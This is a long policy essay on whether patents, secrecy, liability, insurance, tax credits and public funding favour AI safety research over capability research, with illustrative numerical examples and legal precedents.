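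Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then inspect a model's design, but they can learn much less about how the developer trained it. Developers usually don't publish the weights of the most capable models, so outsiders can't inspect the design of those models either.

An American patent on a training method doesn't cover training done abroad. American law restricts imports of products made abroad with a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that the restriction covers only physical goods, not information. A lab could perhaps train a model in London by a method patented only in the United States and sell access to Americans over the internet without infringing the patent.

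Hardware is easier to check for infringement. Singular Computing, a small company, sued Google in 2019, claiming that Google's AI chips infringed its patents. Google had described the chips publicly, so Singular could compare them with its patent claims. Google denied infringement but settled in 2024, during the trial.

Safety inventions vary a lot in how visible they are. If a company sells banks a monitor for AI agents, a patent owner can buy one and test it for infringement. If a lab uses a patented interpretability method to check its own models, nobody outside the lab will know unless the lab publishes the results.

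### Patents that arrive too late

DeepMind filed the *Desjardins* application in January 2019. Squires (2025), in *Superseding Order Convening Appeals Review Panel and Granting Sua Sponte Rehearing*, convened the review panel six years and eight months later. This dispute was unusually long, but an ordinary American application still takes about two years.

AI models go out of date much faster than patents are granted. Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that freely available models consistently match the best closed ones about six months later. At that rate, free models could catch up about four times during an ordinary patent application and 13 times during DeepMind's.

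Some methods last much longer than the models that use them. In 2012, researchers introduced dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Google received a patent on dropout in 2016 and its first transformer patent in 2019, and most language models still use transformers. The wait for these patents did little to reduce their potential value. Delay matters more for the many smaller improvements that researchers replace within a year or two, and an inventor can't always tell in advance which kind theirs will be.

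Thomas Krause, a former solicitor of the US patent office, has argued that the length of a patent should depend on how much an invention costs and how quickly its field moves. Ritti (2025), in *Ex-USPTO solicitor tells White House AI, US patent law, a ‘regulatory mismatch’*, quotes him calling two decades of exclusivity "indefensible" for AI. A shorter term would reduce the reward for a method like the transformer, but would make no difference to one that was already obsolete when its patent was granted.

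A made-up example shows how much of a method's value a patent might recover. Suppose a method is worth 100 to rivals, spread evenly over four years, the patent is granted after two years, and a court has a 50% chance of upholding it. Suppose also that the owner has a 20% chance of discovering that rivals use the invention if it is a training method, but a 90% chance if it is a tool that rivals sell openly. The owner could then expect to recover at most 5 for the training method and 22.5 for the tool.

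| | Training method | Tool sold openly |
|---|---|---|
| Value to rivals over four years | 100 | 100 |
| Value left when the patent arrives | 50 | 50 |
| Allowing for the chance of losing in court | 25 | 25 |
| Allowing for the chance of detection | 5 | 22.5 |

This generously assumes that the owner can charge the full value of the method. Under American law, the owner can seek royalties from the date the application was published only if the rival knew about the application and the patent's claims hardly changed afterwards.

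If broader claims made both patents worth 50% more, the owner of the training method would gain 2.5 and the owner of the tool would gain 11.25. Broader patents would therefore encourage researchers to work on inventions that outsiders can see. This would help safety research only if its inventions were more visible than those of capability research. Broader patents might also draw effort toward building monitors and filters to sell and away from safety work that labs do on their own models.

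### What AI companies do with their patents

Patent offices grant AI patents in large numbers despite all this. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) counted those granted from 2010 to 2023 by the country of the applicant:

| Applicants from | AI patents granted |
|---|---|
| China | 220,463 |
| United States | 80,371 |
| South Korea | 38,054 |
| Japan | 36,436 |
| European Union | 16,689 |

Multinational companies were 23% of the firms but received 56% of the patents. Many of these patents cover uses of AI in products such as cars and medical devices, so the totals are weak evidence of how well patents protect the methods behind a frontier model. Nobody seems to have counted patents on AI safety methods. A count would require deciding how to classify inventions like human-feedback training.

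Google is the clearest example of a company that holds important patents without using them to stop its competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have built businesses on transformers. Google's first transformer patent may not cover decoder-only models, which most chatbots use, but Google received a separate patent on those in 2023. Google also released code for the original transformer under the Apache licence, which lets people use any of Google's patents that the code would infringe. Users lose this permission if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the code. The licence doesn't cover a company that writes a different version from scratch.

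OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. The promise applies as long as the other party doesn't threaten, sue, or harm OpenAI or its users. OpenAI could interpret "harm" broadly, so a competitor might not want to rely on the promise.

Frontier developers appear not to have sued anyone for infringing a patent on a method of training or designing a model, probably because they fear countersuits. This could change if one company falls behind and decides that its patents are worth more than its products.

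Universities sell no AI products, so they have less reason to hold back. In *Owning the Intelligence*, the education sector accounted for less than 3% of applicants but more than 18% of patents. Columbia's lawsuit suggests a university will sometimes sue over a security method.

A patent can also be useful to a company that never enforces it. In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, Rai cites evidence that young firms with patents find it easier to attract investors, and that the first patent matters most. A startup selling safety tools might therefore want a patent even if it could never afford to sue Google. But its investors may care more about whether it has a patent than about how broad the patent is. If so, a change in patent breadth wouldn't affect the startup much.

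### Secrecy and head starts

Companies in most industries have long relied more on other kinds of protection than on patents. In a 1994 survey of about 1,500 American manufacturing laboratories, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked what share of inventions each kind had protected effectively. For new products, the average was 53% for being first to market, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. For new processes, it was 51% for secrecy and 23% for patents. A training method is a process, and a company can use it without showing it to anyone.

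Software companies seem to depend even less on patents. In the 2008 Berkeley Patent Survey, about two thirds of some 700 software startups had no patents and were not applying for any. Both surveys are old, but closed AI models have made it even harder to see how a rival makes something.

AI companies also have large amounts of computing power, which competitors can't copy by reading a paper. Goldstein and Salib argue that this advantage gives the companies only a short lead. They say capability rises with training compute according to a power law, so each improvement takes many times more compute than the last. If each step forward took ten times as much, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only one step behind. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for that step.

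So capability researchers can't rely on a long head start either. But AI companies have still invested enormous sums, and Goldstein and Salib describe the industry as fiercely competitive and highly innovative. Having the best model for six months can attract many customers. Stronger patents on individual methods might not lengthen this lead much, because followers catch up partly by using cheaper compute and their own algorithms.

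Progress also increasingly depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reinforce whatever leads to correct answers. Goldstein and Salib think the quality of the virtual training environments now matters more than data from users. A developer can keep its environments on its own servers, so this trend probably makes secrecy more useful.

Trade secrets leak, especially when employees change jobs. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation. Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives no protection against a company that discovers the same method independently.

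### Why safety findings are harder to keep secret

A customer doesn't need to know how a coding agent works to see that it finishes a task in half the time. A claim that the agent will never deceive its user is much harder to check from a few weeks of use, so outsiders may want to see the method before trusting it. A developer that wants its competitors to behave safely also has a reason to publish its safety methods.

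Safety researchers probably gain less from secrecy than capability researchers do on average, but there are exceptions on both sides. A lab may hide the details of a safety filter because they would help people get past it, while the inventors of dropout and the transformer published both methods.

In the earlier made-up example, capability inventors kept 30% of the value of their inventions and safety inventors kept 10%, with patents accounting for 5 percentage points in each case. If patents stopped working, these shares would fall to 25% and 5%, and safety inventors' relative share, b, would fall from 0.33 to 0.2. At ε = 0.5, the long-run ratio of safety to capability would be 40% lower. Weak patents would therefore favour capability research in this example, even though they are equally weak for both kinds of research.

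It isn't clear that real safety inventors get half their reward from patents. If a lab patents and publishes a safer way to train models, its rivals can use the method privately, as they could with the published deception test in the earlier example. Even a broad patent on such a method might add almost nothing to the lab's reward.

Publishing an invention before applying for a patent can also prevent the patent. In the United States, inventors generally have a year to apply after they publish. In Europe, a paper posted even a day before the application usually makes the invention unpatentable. A safety team that shares its results quickly would have to start applying before it publishes to benefit from stronger European patents, and other researchers might have to wait longer for its findings.

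### If AI systems do the inventing

American law requires a human inventor, as the Federal Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in 2023. But people may use AI to help them invent. In November 2025, the US patent office replaced its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions with a simpler approach that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The office asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite idea of the complete invention.

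Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a cheaper way to train models, and it finds a new one. The engineer probably didn't conceive the method, so the company may be unable to patent it, but the company can still keep it secret. If the system instead found a safety method that the company had to publish to convince regulators, the company couldn't rely on secrecy either.

Applicants could leave out how much the AI did. Rai looked at drug patents that probably involved AI and found almost no description of how the inventors had used it. She thinks applicants may fear that disclosing AI's role would endanger their patents. AI could also make patents harder to get by making more inventions count as obvious, because something that would have surprised an unaided researcher may be routine for one with a good AI system.

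Rai is most concerned that AI will produce huge numbers of half-developed ideas. Speculators could rush to patent them before anyone has shown that they work. Even if the ideas are only published, they could prevent later researchers from getting patents. For example, someone might post 10,000 AI-generated suggestions for monitoring agents. The patent office could then refuse a patent to a team that spent a year proving that one of them worked, because the idea wasn't new. Rai would require better evidence from patent applicants and make it harder for unreliable publications to block patents.

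Cheaper research could also make patents less necessary. In the example with five AI companies, a safety method cost 10 to develop but saved its inventor only 6, so the inventor needed licence fees. If AI reduced the cost to 5, the company would develop the method for its own use, and its rivals could copy it for free. Rai notes that if innovation became dramatically cheaper relative to copying in every field, this would undermine the basic argument for patents, although she doesn't expect it soon.

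AI may reduce the cost of safety research less than it appears to. It might make it cheap to think of a new monitor, but showing that the monitor catches a deceptive system could still take months of trials on expensive models. If trials made up 8 of the original cost of 10, and AI eliminated the other 2, the company would still have to spend 8 to save 6. It would need someone else to pay for part of the testing, but its rivals could read the results without contributing.

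## How could the law favour safety inventions, and would other policies work better?

Most patent reforms apply to every AI invention, so any effect on safety is partly due to chance. A government could instead write rules that favour safety inventions or disfavour dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to decide which inventions belong in each category.

| Option | What it changes | Who decides what counts |
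|---|---|---|
| Broader or longer patents for safety | Safety inventors keep more of what buyers pay | Patent examiners, then courts |
| Faster patents for safety | Protection starts sooner | Patent examiners |
| No patents on dangerous capabilities | Capability inventors keep less | The legislature or a security agency |
| Compulsory licences for safety work | Patent owners can't block safety researchers | A court or agency, which also sets the fee |
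| Patent pools and pledges | Existing inventions become cheaper to use | The patent owners |

### Stronger patents for safety inventions

Broadening only safety patents would raise b, the share of value that safety inventors keep relative to capability inventors, whereas a general reform might not. But legislatures can't set breadth as precisely as they set length. Examiners and courts determine it one patent at a time, by deciding how general a claim can be and which near-copies infringe it. Extra breadth could also hinder safety work, since a firm with a broad patent on monitoring AI agents could block someone else's better monitor.

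Extra years of patent protection would add little for most methods, because they go out of date so quickly. The exception is research that becomes useful only when much more advanced systems exist. If someone applied in 2026 to patent a way to supervise superhuman AI, and nobody needed it until 2044, the patent would have two years left. Drug companies have a similar problem, and since 1984 American law has let them recover up to five years of patent life lost to testing and regulatory review. For AI, the patent term could start when somebody first sells a product using the method, but then nobody could tell in advance when the patent would end.

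Faster patents look more useful. In the earlier made-up example, rivals got four years of value from an invention, and the patent was granted after two. If it were granted after one year instead, the owner of a tool sold openly could expect to recover 33.75 instead of 22.5, and the owner of a training method 7.5 instead of 5. These gains equal those from broader claims in that example.

Several patent offices have tried this for environmental inventions. Britain introduced its Green Channel in 2009. Applicants must explain how their invention helps the environment, but the patent office doesn't normally investigate the explanation. The United States started a pilot programme the same year. It accepted only certain classes of technology until 2010, when that restriction was dropped, and closed in 2012 after accepting about 3,500 applications.

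The economist Antoine Dechezleprêtre studied seven of these programmes in 2013. The programmes shortened the wait for a patent by up to 75%, but only between about 1% and 20% of eligible applicants asked for faster treatment. Many applicants prefer to wait, because a slow application postpones fees and gives them time to adjust their claims. His study does not show that the programmes led to more environmental research. Any applicant in the United States can also buy faster examination for a few thousand dollars, so offering it free for safety inventions would be worth little to a large AI company.

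The law could also reward a safety invention with better treatment for a different patent. The US patent office already does something similar on a small scale through Patents for Humanity, a competition for inventions that help poor people. Winners receive a certificate that they can sell or use to speed up another application. A more generous version might give a safety inventor an extra year of protection on any patent, or let the inventor sell that year.

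An advantage of this reward is that it wouldn't depend on what buyers pay for safety. However, an extra year is only valuable on a patent that earns money, and AI developers rarely collect licence fees. The most likely buyer of the extra year would be a drug company with a profitable medicine, so patients would be paying for AI safety through higher medicine prices.

### What the TRIPS agreement allows

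Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must follow the TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum standards for intellectual property. Article 27 requires them to make patents available in all fields of technology and to grant patent rights without discriminating by field. A law that gave safety inventions broader patents than other software could violate this rule.

Favouring safety inventions might not break the WTO rule against discriminating between fields of technology. In 2000, a WTO panel considered a Canadian law that let generic drug companies use patented drugs to prepare for regulatory approval. The panel distinguished discrimination from treating fields differently for a good reason, and said that countries could make genuine exceptions for problems found only in certain products. A government could argue that AI safety has a special problem because so many of the people it benefits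 aren't customers. It could also argue that safety isn't a field of technology, since a safety method and a capability method may use the same mathematics. No country appears to have challenged the faster examination of green patents.

Only another government, not a company, could file a complaint, and the case could take years. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019, so the losing country could leave the case unresolved by appealing. Article 27 is therefore a reason to draft the law carefully, but probably not an absolute barrier.

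Article 27 also lets countries refuse to patent an invention if they need to prevent its commercial use to protect public order or morality, which includes protecting human life and health. European law, for example, excludes processes for cloning human beings. Countries can't refuse a patent merely because their own law prohibits the invention.

This exception fits an AI tool for designing nerve agents, which a government would want to keep off the market, but not a method that halves the cost of training a chatbot. A government that lets companies sell the resulting chatbots could hardly claim that it needs to prevent commercial use of the method. The exception therefore covers some dangerous uses of AI, but not general capability research, which worries many people more.

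### Refusing patents on dangerous capabilities

The best-known precedent is American nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Inventors could instead ask the Atomic Energy Commission for an award, and a Patent Compensation Board considered claims for payment. In 1953, the commission paid about $300,000 for a 1940 patent by Enrico Fermi and his colleagues on a process for slowing neutrons. The government had used the process to make plutonium for weapons, though the process also had other uses.

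The bar worked partly because it was narrow. Someone who invents a better trigger for a bomb has only one lawful customer, the government, which can decide what to pay without disturbing any other market. Few AI methods are useful only for causing harm, so an AI rule with the same wording would miss almost all capability research. A rule covering everything that could contribute to a dangerous system would cover most of machine learning.

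Refusing a patent also doesn't stop anyone from using the invention. In the earlier example, capability inventors kept 30% of an invention's value and safety inventors kept 10%. Taking away the 5 percentage points that capability inventors got from patents would raise b from 0.33 to 0.40 and, at ε = 0.5, raise the long-run ratio of safety to capability by 20%. Refusal would also prevent the hold-up problem for people adding safety features to capability inventions. But companies would have more reason to keep their methods secret, so outside safety researchers might learn less about those methods.

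A government that thought a method too dangerous to share would need secrecy rules as well. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) regard the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. They note that physicists began keeping nuclear findings secret before the government required it. In 1940, for example, physicists withheld results showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had wrongly concluded that it would not.

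The First Amendment probably protects AI research, which would be a large legal obstacle to classifying it in the United States. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Refusing a patent would probably be easier to defend in court, because the researcher could still publish.

### Licences for safety researchers

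A compulsory licence lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent, in return for a fee set by a court or government agency. It could help a university test a patented training method, or a small firm sell a monitor for somebody else's agent.

Universities have a stronger case for a compulsory licence in the United States than in most of Europe, where the law usually lets people study a patented invention without a licence. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that the American research exemption covers little more than satisfying curiosity, and that research advancing a university's ordinary business can infringe. Few patent owners sue universities over research, so a compulsory licence might have little practical benefit, and it wouldn't give researchers access to model weights.

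TRIPS allows compulsory licences, but the applicant must normally try to negotiate first, and the patent owner must receive adequate payment. If someone needs the licence because using a second patented invention would infringe the first patent, the second invention must be an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. A safety monitor for an AI agent could fail this test if it mainly protects people who never bought the agent, because most of its value wouldn't appear in sales.

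The fee matters as much as the right to a licence. In the earlier example of a monitor for AI agents, the hold-up problem would return if a court awarded the patent owner half of the monitor's value to customers. The firm would need to know before it started that the fee would be below 4.

American law already has one compulsory licence tied to safety. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can order a patent owner to license an invention that others need in order to meet certain emission limits, if no reasonable alternative exists and the owner's refusal would seriously reduce competition. Nobody appears to have obtained a licence this way, but the possibility of a court order may influence negotiations. If a future law required AI companies to use a patented safety method, a similar clause would limit the price the owner could charge.

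### Pools and pledges

Patent owners can also solve some of these problems without the government. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together for a single fee. A pool would help the monitor firm in the example, which made a loss because four patent holders each asked for 1.5. The owners of the patents needed for MPEG-2, a standard for compressing video, formed a pool in the 1990s and hired an independent expert to check which patents were essential. A safety pool could use a similar expert, who would also have to judge whether each invention improved safety.

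Patent pools can also influence the direction of research. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser studied the sewing-machine pool of 1856 to 1877 and found that it seems to have shifted invention toward a different, technically inferior kind of stitch, because the pool made it harder for outsiders to compete using the main technology. A pool for AI safety methods could have the same effect if it charged outsiders much more than members.

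A pledge not to enforce patents costs the owner little and avoids licence fees, but it doesn't fund new inventions and, as the Eco-Patent Commons showed, may not lead anyone to use the existing ones. A pledge could instead come with conditions. The Broad Institute, which holds important gene-editing patents, licensed them to the seed company Monsanto in 2016 on the condition that Monsanto didn't use them to make sterile seeds or for gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. An AI lab could similarly license a capability method only to companies that test their models for dangerous abilities.

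Each patent owner defines safety in its own licence conditions, so the government doesn't have to, but an owner will probably never define it in a way that restricts its own products. The conditions also bind only companies that need the licence, and a rival could secretly use most AI methods without one.

### How capability work could pass as safety

Suppose a company invents a planning method that lets a coding agent finish its work in half as many steps. If safety inventions qualified for broader patents, the company's lawyers could describe the method as "a method for reducing the number of unsupervised actions taken by an AI agent". The description would be accurate, since an agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to delete the wrong file. But customers would buy the method for its speed, and the patent would cover every use of it.

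Even accurate examiners would have trouble reserving the extra protection for safety inventions. Suppose there are 90 capability inventions and 10 safety inventions, every inventor applies for the extra protection, and examiners classify 90% of each kind correctly. They would accept 9 safety inventions and 9 capability inventions, so half the extra protection would go to capability inventions.

The rule would still favour safety on average, because a safety inventor would have a 90% chance of extra protection and a capability inventor only 10%. But companies would probably work hardest to disguise their most valuable capability inventions. Real examiners would also struggle to be right 90% of the time, because they typically have about 20 hours for an application and don't run experiments.

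A stricter rule could require the applicant to show that the invention makes a fixed model safer without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend this kind of test for research. For the planning method, an independent laboratory could measure how many times the agent deletes the wrong file per hour of work it completes, and how difficult a task it can finish. The planner would fail if it enabled the agent to finish harder tasks. Human-feedback training might also fail, and a rule that excludes everything useful would exclude the safety methods that companies are most likely to adopt.

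A government could also limit the extra protection to safety uses. The owner of the planning method would then have broad protection against companies that used it in monitors and ordinary protection against those that used it to build faster agents. Courts would have to decide what each rival was using the method for, but the owner would gain less by disguising a capability invention as a safety one.

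### Exclusivity modelled on orphan drugs

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 rewards American companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves such a drug, it generally can't approve the same drug from another company for the same disease for seven years. The company doesn't need a patent, and the seven years start at approval, so long trials don't use them up. The act also introduced a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress cut to a quarter in 2017.

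The act seems to have worked. The economist Wesley Yin estimated in 2008 that it increased new trials for established rare diseases by roughly 70%. The increase lasted for the more common of these diseases but not for the rarest, probably because a tax credit or a monopoly is worth less when a disease has very few patients. His estimate covers the whole package of incentives, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from exclusivity alone.

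Relabelling occurred even under this act, although its definition is much clearer than any available for AI safety. A disease usually qualifies if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. In later work, Yin found that companies also responded by developing drugs for rare subdivisions of common diseases. Some subdivisions make medical sense, because a drug may work only on tumours with a particular mutation, but companies may have defined others to get the reward.

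Article 27 might not apply to a similar right for AI, since it wouldn't be a patent. The bigger problem is that American AI companies don't need approval to sell a model, so no agency can reward one company by refusing to approve another's product, as the FDA can with drugs. Mark and Scher discuss an approval system for AI modelled partly on the FDA's. If the government adopted one, the inventor of a new monitor could get two years in which no other developer could use it to win approval. But this would make every other company wait two years for a method that the regulator already thought was good.

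### Who pays for what

Grants, prizes, tax credits, liability and insurance can encourage safety research without changing patents. The earlier example with five AI companies shows how these policies differ. In that example, the safety method saves each company 6 and outsiders 70, but nobody develops it without any policy, whether it costs 10 or 40.

If courts made the companies pay for all the harm to outsiders in equal shares, each would owe 14 of the 70, so adopting the method would save it 20 instead of 6.

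| Policy | If the method costs 10 | If it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Developed | Not developed |
| 25% tax credit | Not developed | Not developed |
| Patent and 25% tax credit | Developed | Just breaks even |
| Full liability | Developed | Not developed |
| Patent and full liability | Developed | Developed |
| Grant for the whole cost | Developed | Developed |

A patent alone addresses the spillover but brings in at most 30. If the law instead imposes liability alone, it addresses the externality, but the inventor gains only 20 if rivals can copy the method for free. With both policies, the inventor saves 20 and can charge each of its four rivals up to 20, so the method is worth up to 100 to the inventor, the same as its value to society. The two policies are therefore complements, at least in this example, and patents would do more for safety in a country where AI companies had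 to pay for the harm they caused.

A large enough tax credit can make up for both problems, though it addresses neither directly. The inventing company would need a credit of 40% to develop the cheaper method and 85% to develop the more expensive one. A grant can cover the full cost, and the government can make the result free to everyone, but an official has to choose the method in advance.

A prize is like a grant, except that the government pays only for success. A company would need a prize of at least 4 for the cheaper method and 34 for the expensive one, plus something for the risk of failure. Prizes work best when success is easy to check. For example, organizers could train 100 models, secretly training half of them to deceive users, and pay whoever best identified that half. A prize for "making AI safe" would be much harder to judge.

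### Liability and research direction

Gans's 2025 model in the *Journal of Public Economics* is the most detailed comparison of liability with other policies. In the model, a fixed number of scientists can work on either of two competing versions of a new technology, A and B. Nobody knows at first whether A or B is harmful, and people can find out only by using them. In each of two periods, research may improve either version by a fixed amount.

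Suppose each improvement is worth 10 and a harmful technology does 12 in damage. The damage depends on how much people use the technology, not on how good it is. After the first period, technology A has been improved once and has turned out to be harmful. Technology B has not been improved, so nobody has used it. A is now worth 10 − 12 = −2. A second improvement would make it worth 20 − 12 = 8, while a first improvement to B would make B worth 10 minus the expected damage.

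Scientists should mostly work on B if its chance of being harmful is below about 17%, and mostly on A if the chance is higher, even though they know A is harmful. Gans calls this second choice doubling down. Improving A could make it good enough to justify its harm, while B might turn out to be just as harmful and less useful.

Gans then ranks four policies by how much they benefit society:

- A ban on research into the harmful technology is the worst. It directs scientists to B, but companies continue using the old version of A, which does more harm than good.
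- A ban on using the harmful technology directs scientists to B as well and also stops the harm from A. But nobody can benefit from A even if it could have become good enough.
- A tax on using the harmful technology is at least as good as a ban on using it, because companies can still use A if it improves enough to be worth the tax. But Gans assumes that the government taxes only proven harm, so B pays nothing while its safety is unknown and attracts too many scientists.
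- Liability for actual harm is at least as good as the tax, because companies using B have to consider that they might end up paying for damage too.

This order depends on the size of the harm. If the damage were above 20 in this example, even the improved version of A would do more harm than good, which strengthens the case for a ban. Liability also works less well if companies can't pay. In Gans's model, a company pays at most what it gained from the technology, so a company using B after one improvement would pay 10 for damage of 12. Gans also assumes that both the makers and the users of a technology are liable, which courts might not accept. He admits that expecting the liability system to work this smoothly is optimistic.

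A catastrophe caused by advanced AI could break both conditions. It could do far more damage than the technology was worth, and the company responsible might go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. People also couldn't learn about this kind of harm by waiting for it to happen. The model is therefore more relevant to AI systems that occasionally give bad advice or delete files than to the loss of control over AI.

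The model also describes two rival technologies rather than capability and safety. A and B could be two ways of building an AI system, one easier to supervise than the other, but they don't represent an AI system and its monitor.

Gans finds that if crowding isn't a problem and every company pays a tax equal to the harm it can expect to cause, scientists choose the right technology without a separate research policy. In the climate model, by contrast, research subsidies are needed as well as a carbon tax. The results probably differ because Gans's model ends after two periods, which leaves little time for today's research to spill over into later research. A tax on harm doesn't correct for that spillover, and AI research seems more like the climate model in this respect.

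A government could also penalize companies for failing to invent something. In *Regulating Innovation*, Fisher agrees with an article by Ian Ayres and Amy Kapczynski that such penalties can sometimes work better than intellectual property or funding. For instance, the government could fine AI companies for every year in which their agents caused more than a certain number of accidents per million tasks. It would need to know that someone could prevent the accidents, but not how.

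Penalties can also be too high. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) warn in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that overly strong regulation makes companies experiment less and invest even less in innovation, which is usually underfunded already. If a fine drove small firms out of AI, some of the lost research would be safety research.

### Compulsory insurance

If a company can't pay for a catastrophe, making it liable for the whole cost won't change its behaviour much. An insurer with enough money could pay more of the cost, and would want the company to be careful. But insurance can also make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard.

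*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines which effect is likely to be larger. Insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or make them pay part of each claim. Some have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to take superficial safety measures to avoid being sued.

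The paper argues that insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt people other than an AI company's customers. Customers already push companies to avoid ordinary product failures, so insurers can add less there. The paper recommends requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks and encouraging them to form one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research.

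A mutual insurer could in principle address both the spillover and the externality. In the example with five companies, suppose the companies were fully liable and all belonged to the same insurer. The safety method would save the insurer and its members 100 in total, so the insurer could pay 40 to develop it and give it to all five for free, and nobody would need a patent. Even if the insurance covered only half the harm to outsiders, the method would save 65, which is still more than it cost to develop.

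This depends on whether courts can trace harm to a developer and whether the insurer can estimate the risk of harms that have never occurred. A single insurer owned by the leading labs would also bring them together to discuss safety research, much as the American carmakers' agreement did for pollution controls. But unlike the carmakers, who didn't pay for smog, the insurer would have to pay if its members did too little.

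### Tax credits for safety research

In the SMU Law Review article *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose using the tax system to favour AI safety. They say AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They think American politicians are unlikely to accept rules that seem to slow American companies in a race with China. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

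One proposal has three parts: a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. A TaxProf Blog post that appears to discuss this proposal describes credits for spending the government can verify, such as alignment research and tests of whether attackers can trick a model. The post traces the idea to the tax credit for orphan drugs.

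Each part addresses a different problem. The research credit compensates inventors for benefits that go to others. Taking money back from unsafe developers addresses the externality by making unsafe products less profitable. The consumer incentive raises w, the weight buyers put on safety, which would also make patents on safety methods more valuable.

The tax authority would have to decide what counts as safety research. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025), an earlier draft, recognizes the risk of safety-washing and suggests requiring detailed documentation and using industry benchmarks. Benchmarks may not help much if they largely measure capability. The tax authority has experience deciding whether work counts as research, but judging the purpose of that research requires a different skill.

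The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a 25% tax credit for a developer that spends more on qualifying research than it did the year before. The developer would have to publish its findings, apart from details that could be dangerous, and maintain a public policy on how it will manage the risks of more powerful models.

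The publication requirement would let every company use the results, whereas a patent holder could charge for their use or prevent it. But the proposal defines safety broadly. ARI lists eight areas, including alignment, data privacy and resistance to attacks. Customers already pay for some of this work, so part of the credit would go to research that companies would do anyway.

Comparing spending with the previous year could also weaken the incentive. Suppose a 25% credit covers only the increase, and a developer's safety budget rises from 100 to 120. The developer receives 5, or 15 if it also relabels 40 of capability research as safety research. If its budget grows every year, spending an extra 10 earns 2.5 this year but raises next year's baseline by 10, which reduces next year's credit by 2.5. The developer gains little beyond getting the money earlier. The original American research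 credit of 1981 had a similar flaw, because its baseline was the average of the previous three years, and Congress changed the formula in 1989. A fixed baseline would work better here too.

A company with no taxable profit also gets no immediate benefit from a tax credit unless it can sell the credit or receive it in cash. This would hurt startups that build safety tools more than it would hurt Google.

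*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. Once AI passed one, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Patents are a poor tool for this because a new patent law would take years to influence what companies invent.

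### Publicly funded research

The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A national commission had recommended in 2021 raising the government's spending on this research to $16 billion by 2025. Private investment covers much more than research, but it is so much larger than public spending that public money is unlikely to change how much AI research gets done. Public money could still make a large difference to safety research, which is a small field.

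Some evidence suggests that public funding has influenced AI's direction. *The direction of technical change in AI* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) analysed 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Government bodies, mostly the armed forces and NASA, owned 929 of them, and another 3,597 acknowledged government funding. Together these made up less than 4% of the total. The paper traced chains of patents that built on each other and measured how much each patent influenced the chains that followed, rather than just counting citations.

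Government-funded patents had a large influence on these chains, especially patents that government bodies filed themselves. The effect was strongest in AI's early years and weakened as private incentives took over. The results held when Iori and colleagues used statistical methods intended to allow for the possibility that the government had chosen promising subjects.

This study doesn't separate safety research from capability research, and the military presumably wanted capability. It also can't measure the influence of unpatented research. But if public money matters most while a field is young, it may be more useful for neglected subjects, such as risks from interactions between AI systems, than for methods that companies already sell.

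RAND, an American research organization, has studied whether a much larger public programme would be worthwhile. It used break-even analysis, which estimates how much benefit a programme must produce to cover its cost. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page for public discussion of the study, RAND examined whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

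Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and an AI catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The programme breaks even if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A government can do this calculation without knowing how likely the catastrophe is, but it still has to judge whether the research could achieve even a reduction that small.

### The case for using patents anyway

The best argument for patents is that they need no public budget and no official to choose projects. The founders of SawStop thought they could stop a saw blade before it cut off a finger, and they didn't have to convince a grant committee first. If they had been wrong, taxpayers would have lost nothing. Patent law is also likely to outlast a grant programme, which is an advantage if safety and capability are complements.

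The users of an invention bear the cost of its patent. A tax-funded grant spreads the cost over everyone, which seems fairer when most of the people the invention protects aren't customers.

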